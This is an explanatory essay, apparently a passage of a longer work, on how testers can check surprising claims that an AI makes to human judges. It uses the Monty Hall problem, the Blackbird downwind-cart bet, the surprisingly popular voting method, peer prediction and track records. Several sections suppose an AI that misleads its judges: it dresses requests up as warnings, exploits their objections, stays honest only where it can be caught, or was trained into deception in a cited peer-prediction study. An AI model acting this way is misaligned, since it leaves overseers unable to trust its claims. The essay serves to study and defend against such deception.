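A "no verdict" result helps less when someone has to act. If a hospital uses the old treatment until a new one passes, the patient gets the old one whether the new one is labelled "no verdict" or "rejected". Allowing "no verdict" also makes a dishonest advocate's job easier, since confusing the judge is enough to keep a truth from getting credit. The label is useful mainly if it leads to further checking, such as a longer debate or a different kind of test.

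### The price of rejecting a warning

Someone who accepts all of this might still think it is worth losing some truths to block falsehoods. If half of truths are demonstrable, the test blocks 80 falsehoods and loses 40 truths, which is better than accepting everything as long as accepting a falsehood does more than half as much harm as losing a truth. If only a tenth are demonstrable, accepting a falsehood has to do at least 80 percent as much harm. Either condition could easily hold for an AI that might be trying to mislead its judges.

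However, the test is more likely to reject truths that are hard to argue. In the first case, 35 of the 40 rejected truths are hard to argue, while 45 of the 60 that pass are demonstrable. The test is therefore most useful for claims the judges might have been able to check themselves, and least useful for those where the AI's extra ability matters most.

Rejecting a true insight does the most harm when the insight is a warning. Suppose an AI says that a dam will fail within a year, although it has passed every inspection. The engineers' case is short and familiar, and the AI's depends on a long analysis of how water moves through the rock. If emptying the reservoir costs $1 million and a collapse would cost $100 million, emptying it is worthwhile whenever the warning has more than a 1 percent chance of being true. On the assumed numbers, a warning that has failed the test still has a much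 higher chance than that, even if only a tenth of such warnings are true.

This reasoning can go too far. If one such warning in 1,000 is true, the chance that a warning is true after it fails the test is below 0.1 percent, and the owners should leave the reservoir full. An AI that wanted to influence its judges could also present any request as a warning and claim as much harm as it needed to persuade them. Alexander thought people were wise to resist that sort of manipulation. It therefore seems sensible to respond to a failed warning with cheap, reversible steps, such as lowering the water a little and drilling into the rock to see whether the AI is right.

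## How to tell a hard-to-argue truth from an unsupported claim

Anyone whose claim fails a both-sides persuasion test can say that the judges rejected it only because it is counterintuitive. Someone who argues for switching doors in the Monty Hall problem could say this with good reason, but an astrologer could say it just as easily.

In *Counterintuitive Pseudoscience Propagates by Exploiting the Mind’s Communication Evaluation Mechanisms*, Mermelstein and German (2021) tried to explain why beliefs like astrology spread even though they sound wrong. Surveys suggest that at least 40 percent of Americans believe in extrasensory perception and 25 percent believe that the position of the stars affects life on Earth. Both beliefs conflict with intuitions people have from infancy, for example that objects can't affect each other at a distance.

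Mermelstein and German propose that people who hear such a claim often remember it with a label, such as "my friends believe that", without accepting or rejecting it. A claim that breaks only a few expectations is easy to remember, and people repeat it partly to find out what others think. In one study, adults found statements like "a cactus that liked to sing" less believable than ordinary ones, but more interesting and more worth passing on. As the claim spreads, people may hear it from a source that looks authoritative or hear a good-sounding argument for it. Mermelstein and German based this proposal on earlier studies and did not test it directly, but it makes it plausible that surprise helps a claim spread whether or not evidence supports it.

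To keep counterintuitive truths from losing to false answers, a tester needs checks that a true claim would pass more often than an unsupported one. Judging surprising claims more leniently would not solve the problem.

### Settling the question without persuading anyone

The best checks test a claim independently of the judges' opinions. Proof-checking software settled some of the surprising mathematical claims of 2026, and Erdős accepted the answer to the Monty Hall problem after seeing a simulation, though a correct decision tree had not convinced him. If a claim predicts an event, the tester can also wait to see whether it happens.

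An unsupported claim can appear to pass a check when the check correctly answers a different question. Proof-checking software confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the claimant says. If a programmer simulates the Monty Hall problem with a host who opens doors at random, and discards the games where he reveals the car, switching will win half the time.

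A claimant can easily abuse predictions by making many of them. Someone who makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 5 percent chance of coming true by luck, has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one right. The tester should count all the predictions, including the ones that failed.

### A bet on a wind-powered cart

In May 2021, Derek Muller, who runs the YouTube science channel Veritasium, posted a video of himself driving a wind-powered vehicle called Blackbird. Its creator, the engineer Rick Cavallaro, said it could travel directly downwind faster than the wind. Alexander Kusenko, a physics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Muller that this was impossible.

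The short argument for the plausible but wrong answer is that a vehicle moving downwind at the speed of the wind has no air moving past it, so the wind can't push it any faster.

The true explanation is that Blackbird's wheels turn its propeller, which pushes air backwards like a fan. Suppose the cart is moving at 28 miles per hour in a 10 mph tailwind, so that it meets a headwind of 18 mph. Power is force times speed. If turning the propeller holds the wheels back with a force of 100 newtons, the wheels supply power in proportion to 100 × 28. The propeller pushes against air that passes at only 18 mph, so without losses the same power produces a larger force:

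100 × 28 / 18 ≈ 156 newtons

The cart could lose about a third of that power and still have a little forward push. The energy comes from the wind, which the propeller slows relative to the ground.

This explanation was not new. The references for Veritasium's *A Physics Prof Bet Me $10,000 I'm Wrong* include a 1969 paper called *Faster than the Wind*, a 2009 analysis by Mark Drela and a 2013 physics olympiad exam. But the argument was hard to win. A judge who went by credentials would have sided with Kusenko, and Muller admitted, in an interview that ScienceAlert republished, that he did not understand how Blackbird worked when he first drove it.

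The two men bet $10,000. According to Vice's *A Physicist and a YouTuber Made a $10,000 Bet*, the science communicators Bill Nye and Neil deGrasse Tyson and the physicist Sean Carroll witnessed the agreement. Under its terms, a demonstration with "a model vehicle with the same principle of operation" would count as sufficient evidence.

That term mattered because Kusenko had a reasonable objection to the outdoor test. If a gust sped up the cart and then died down, the cart would briefly outrun the remaining wind. Muller replied with data from a run in which Blackbird accelerated for two minutes, which gusts could hardly explain. He also asked another YouTuber, Xyla Foxlin, to build a model cart to run on a treadmill.

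A treadmill in a still room has no gusts. If the belt moves backwards at 10 mph and the cart stays in one place, the surface passes under the cart at 10 mph and the air around it is still, just as they would if the cart were travelling at 10 mph with a 10 mph tailwind. If the cart then moves forward along the belt, it is going faster than the wind. Vice's *Science YouTuber Wins $10,000 Bet With Physicist* reports that Foxlin's cart did this consistently once she fixed some design flaws.

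Kusenko paid, but the two sides disagreed about what he had conceded. According to ScienceAlert, he still maintained that Blackbird could beat the wind only slightly and for short periods, and Cavallaro complained that Kusenko had conceded on a technicality. In *Discussion of propeller-assisted straight-downwind land sailing faster than the wind*, Kusenko accepted that such sailing is possible but called the video inconclusive and suggested that vibration might explain the treadmill result. He also noted that the agreed claim included the propeller working like a fan rather than a wind turbine. He thought it worked as both, but declined to "haggle over a technicality".

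The wager settled who would pay but not why the cart works, which is roughly what a check of this kind should do. Its main flaw was that the terms mixed the two questions. A tester should bet only on what will happen and name an umpire in advance. This bet depended on the loser's willingness to concede, and someone promoting an unsupported claim might never do so.

Confidence didn't help show who was right. Muller said he never saw a way he could lose, and Kusenko said the laws of physics meant he was risking nothing. A person's willingness to bet is weak evidence unless they often bet and win.

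Many claims have no experiment that could settle them soon. For those, the tester has to go back to the arguments.

### Reusing an argument where it is wrong

In the changed-problem check, a tester applies an argument to a similar problem where its conclusion is false. If the argument still persuades people, its success on the original problem is only weak evidence that its conclusion there is true.

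Trouche and colleagues did this with the Paul and Linda puzzle. The original asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person, and the changed version asked whether a married person is looking at another married person. If Linda is married, then Paul, who is also married, is looking at a married person. If she isn't, no married person is looking at another, so the right answer is now "cannot be determined".

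The researchers showed people the same two arguments as before. On the original puzzle, 21 of the 50 people who started out wrong switched to "yes". On the changed puzzle, only 1 of the 26 people who started out right switched to "yes".

This comes close to measuring how often the argument would persuade people if its conclusion were false. A both-sides test can only estimate that rate from how often the rival argument succeeds. Here the two rates are 42 percent and about 4 percent, so the likelihood ratio is about 11. But with only 26 people, the second rate could be as high as 20 percent, which would lower the ratio to about 2.

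The comparison also has a weakness, because part of the difference may come from how natural each answer felt and not from people following the logic. The 26 people had two reasons to keep their answer, since it was both correct and intuitive, while the 50 people on the original puzzle had only intuition.

A stricter look-alike keeps every premise the argument relies on and changes something the argument ignores. For example, one argument for switching doors in the Monty Hall problem is that "your first door keeps its 1/3 because the host could not open it". In the random-host version, he still could not open that door, but switching no longer helps. If judges accept the argument in both games, as they probably would, the tester should discard the argument.

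By contrast, Fallis and Lewis describe a mean host who opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the car. Switching always loses in that game, but the game would be a poor test of the same argument because the opened door obviously reveals something about the first pick. Judges who reject the argument there could still be fooled by it elsewhere.

A tester can sometimes identify an unsupported claim that resembles a counterintuitive truth without working out the right answer. Suppose two contestants pick doors 1 and 2, and the host opens door 3, which happens to hide a goat. The first contestant can argue that door 1 still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the prize, so door 2 has a 2/3 chance. The second can use the same argument to show that door 1 has a 2/3 chance. These conclusions contradict each other, so the argument is bad.

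A true claim can fail this check if its advocate argues badly. A failure counts only against the argument, so the advocate should get another try. In the Monty Hall problem, the better argument is to work out, for each possible location of the car, how likely the host was to open door 3 and show a goat. This gives the right answer whatever rule the host follows in opening a door.

An unsupported claim might pass the test if the tester picks a similar problem that is too easy, or if the claimant writes an argument too specific to apply to any other problem. The tester should treat an argument as untested if it can't be applied to another problem, or if nobody in the field knows the answer to a similar one.

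### The surprisingly popular answer

People who know a counterintuitive truth often know that others will get it wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses this to choose between answers.

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in that state. The capital is actually Harrisburg. The method has three steps:

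1. Ask each person to answer yes or no.
2. Ask each person what percentage of the others will answer yes.
3. Choose the answer that got more votes than people predicted on average.

Most people who answer yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who answer no expect to be in the minority. So "no" gets more votes than predicted, and the method picks it even though more people answered yes.

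The researchers illustrate the logic with two possible worlds. In the real world, 60 percent of people answer yes. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90 percent would. People know both figures but not which world they are in. If they start with even odds and use Bayes' rule to update on their own answer, they should predict the following.

| Voter | Share of voters | Probability that "no" is right | Predicted "no" vote |
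|---|---|---|---|
| Answers yes | 60% | 40% | 22% |
| Answers no | 40% | 80% | 34% |

The average prediction is that 27 percent will answer no, but 40 percent do.

The general condition is simple. Let T be the share of people who vote for an answer when it is true, F the share who would vote for it if it were false, and p the probability that one person gives it. That person predicts a vote of:

p × T + (1 − p) × F

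If T is larger than F, this can't exceed T, and it is less than T for anyone who isn't certain. A true answer therefore gets more votes than people predict on average. In the ideal model, T is larger than F because people vote for an answer only when their evidence for it is strong enough. The proof also assumes that people share background knowledge, know both T and F, get their evidence independently and answer honestly. It applies to very large groups and to questions with two answers.

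People's predictions of how others will vote supply information that the votes lack. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that finding the right answer requires knowing how people would have voted if a different answer were true. Prelec and his co-authors proved that votes and confidence ratings alone can't provide this, even from ideal respondents.

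The method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions about American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge. On the 290 questions with confidence data, the method made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2 percent fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though the last difference could have been due to chance.

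The art questions show how a correct minority can win. An art professional shown a $100,000 work had about a 30 percent chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, and a majority recognised this only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular method needed only about a quarter of the votes to classify a work as expensive.

### When nobody knows, or somebody lies

The method finds knowledge that a minority of judges already have. If no judge has any evidence about the answer, judges will vote the same way whether it is true or false, so T equals F and the predictions contain nothing useful. This happens when only the AI knows the truth. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by the evidence available to the people answering.

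In practice, some answer will usually get more votes than predicted, because people don't know exactly how others will vote. Suppose 15 percent of people believe an unsupported astrological claim. The believers predict 20 percent support, and everyone else predicts 5 percent. The average prediction is about 7 percent, so the claim is surprisingly popular, but this shows only that nonbelievers underestimate the number of believers.

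Dishonest predictions can also change the result. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the method was designed for people who do not answer strategically. If 100 people answer the Philadelphia question as in the table, but 20 of the yes voters falsely predict that everyone will answer no, the average predicted share of no answers rises from 27 to 42 percent. The actual share, 40 percent, is then lower than predicted, so the method picks yes.

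Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, which pays people for accurately predicting others' answers and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. It may not deter someone who cares more about the result than the payment.

The same idea can't show which advocate to trust, because honest and dishonest advocates can both predict the judges' mistakes. An advocate who understands the Monty Hall problem can predict that most judges will say one half, and what reason they will give, but so can a liar who has read about the experiments. An AI that knows a great deal about people could predict the objections to almost any surprising claim, true or false. Good predictions are evidence that it understands the judges, but it would need the same understanding to mislead them.

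### Peer prediction with AI models

Researchers have started to use a related idea, called peer prediction, to check AI systems without knowing the right answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had several AI models answer the same question and scored each answer by how much it helped a separate, often much weaker model predict the others' answers:

log P(another model's answer, after seeing this one) − log P(another model's answer, before seeing it)

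For example, if the weak model gives another model's answer a probability of 20 percent before and 40 percent after, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that an informed answer should help predict less informed ones. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess the mistakes others will make, but someone who gets it wrong can't work backwards to the right answer.

The method relies on an older theorem that if all the models share the same background beliefs, each does best by honestly reporting its own answer as long as the others do. Qiu and colleagues proved an approximate version for models with different background beliefs. That version requires a large and varied pool of models.

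In the experiments, researchers took a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that earlier training had made deceptive. They trained it again using peer prediction scores from a model about 60 times smaller, which restored most of its lost truthfulness. Peer prediction worked even when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. By contrast, a weak model asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

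These results make peer prediction a promising check on lying, but they are less informative about surprising truths because both theorems concern models reporting what they believe. If all the models believe the same plausible error, they can report it honestly and predict each other's answers very well. A lone model that knows better would score well only if the weak model could infer the others' mistake from its correct answer. The weak model might not be able to do this when the truth is as hard to follow as those that lose to false answers in persuasion tests.

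### Teaching the judge and testing again

A judge who understands an argument should be able to apply it to a new problem. The tester can therefore teach the judge the reasoning behind a claim, then set problems that require the same reasoning and whose answers the tester already knows.

Some of the new problems should have a different answer from the one the judge has just learned, as one of the Swiss students' follow-up puzzles did. For example, a judge who has only learned to switch in the Monty Hall problem will give the wrong answer when the host opens a door at random.

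Trouche and colleagues also retested the French 10-year-olds on new versions of the three arithmetic problems. Some children had heard an experimenter explain the solution, and others had discussed the problem in groups. For the discussion groups, the table includes only children who already had the right answer or encountered it in their group.

| Problem | Right at first, alone | Right on new version after a discussion that included the right answer | Right on new version after the experimenter's explanation |
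|---|---|---|---|
| Machines making objects | 7% | 63% | 57% |
| Textbook problem | 13% | 56% | 55% |
| Stamp collector | 25% | 44% | 57% |

The discussion figures include the children who had the answer and rest on the assumption that all of them spoke up, so they somewhat overstate how much the other children learned from the discussion. None of the differences between the last two columns was statistically significant. The new versions differed only superficially from the originals, so a child could have passed by copying the steps.

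The new problems must also be at the right level. In another of their experiments, all but one of the people who had solved the original puzzle unaided failed the new one, and the researchers concluded that the new puzzle was a poor test. A tester should try the new problems on people who already understand the subject before drawing conclusions from a judge's failure.

Unsupported claims can also be taught. An astrology teacher could train students to read birth charts, and with enough practice they might all read a new chart the same way. Their agreement would show that they had learned the system, but not that the system is right. The correct answers to the new problems therefore have to come from a source other than the teacher, such as a count, a measurement or a proof.

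For probability puzzles, Fallis and Lewis recommend teaching people to ask how likely the evidence is under each possible explanation. This is a good lesson to test because it applies to many problems with known answers. For example, a judge who learned it on the rare disease problem should be able to explain why a positive result means something quite different when half the population is ill.

Teaching the judge can't help the tester tell a hard-to-argue truth from an unsupported claim if the judge lacks the concepts and can't learn them in time. The schoolchildren who confused two kinds of speed needed a physics course before anyone could fairly test whether they understood the argument.

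### The claimant's record on surprising claims

When nobody can explain the reasons for a claim, the tester may still know how often the claimant has been right. Mermelstein and German note that laypeople usually trust surprising scientific results because science in general has been reliable in the past, and that pseudoscience gains credibility by looking like science.

The most rel­evant track record for judging a surprising claim is how often the claimant's earlier surprising claims held up when somebody checked them. Someone who makes 98 ordinary claims and 2 surprising ones could be right 98 percent of the time and still be wrong about both surprising ones.

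Records can look good by luck. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right, and that person may be the only one we hear from. Even without such selection, a claimant with no errors in 30 claims could still have a true error rate of nearly 10 percent. It would take about 300 claims without an error to bring that down to 1 percent.

An AI's track record on checkable claims may not carry over to claims nobody can check, so even an excellent record could be almost useless for judging those. Developers can train an AI on questions with known answers, so it may be better at them. An AI that wants to mislead its judges also has a reason to be honest whenever they might catch it.

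The tester can reduce this problem by hiding which claims are checkable. One way is to ask about results that researchers have obtained but not published. Another is to go back to claims that became checkable only after the AI made them. Neither method helps with questions that may never have an answer, such as whether a value judgement is correct.

### One procedure for three claims

The checks work best in a fixed order, starting with those that depend least on the judges' opinions.

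1. Write down the claim and its rival, including every rule and deadline that could change the answer.
2. If a proof checker, simulation or experiment can settle the question now, use it. Accept the claim if it passes and reject it if the result supports the rival.
3. Otherwise, have both advocates argue, and try each argument on a look-alike problem where its conclusion is false. Discard any argument that still persuades people there.
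4. Teach judges the arguments that survive, and test them on new problems with known answers. If the judges who pass mostly reach the claim, accept it. If they mostly reach the rival, reject it.
5. If no argument survives, or the judges can't learn it, look at the claimant's record on similar surprising claims. Accept the claim only if the record makes it likely enough for the decision at hand. Otherwise, record no verdict.

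Peer predictions can help a tester decide which claims deserve this much work. The tester should check a surprisingly popular claim sooner, but shouldn't accept it for that reason alone.

Three claims serve as examples. The first is that switching doors wins two times in three in the Monty Hall problem. The second is that switching wins just as often when the host opens a door at random and happens to reveal a goat. The third is an AI's forecast that the price of copper will halve within a year, based on a pattern the AI can't explain.

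| Step | Switching, standard rules | Switching, random host | Copper forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the terms | Host must show a goat | Host shows a goat by chance | Name the price index and the date |
| 2. Outside check | Switching wins about 267 of 400 games | Switching wins about 200 of 400 games | None for a year |
| 3. Look-alike problem | Not needed | Not needed | No argument to try |
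| 4. Teach and retest | Not needed | Not needed | Nothing to teach |
| 5. Record | Not needed | Not needed | Right on 2 of 4 similar forecasts |
| Result | Accept | Reject | No verdict |

The simulation makes the first two cases easy. Chance would usually move the totals by only about 10 games, so 400 games are plenty to tell 267 wins from 200.

The procedure should also tell them apart without a computer, though less reliably. An advocate of switching might argue in both games that the first door keeps its 1/3 chance, and the tester would discard that argument after trying it on the two contestants. An advocate who compared how likely the evidence was in each case would probably do better. Judges who had learned that method and passed a retest on diseases and coloured balls should put the chance of winning by switching at 2/3 with the standard host and 1/2 with the random one.

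The tester can't yet judge the copper forecast because the AI's record in this invented example, 2 right out of 4, is too short. That record is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. If the AI had been right on 45 of 50 such forecasts, without knowing which ones the tester would count, the tester could reasonably accept the new forecast today without learning the reason for it. With only four past forecasts, the tester should write down the terms of the new one and check the price in a year.
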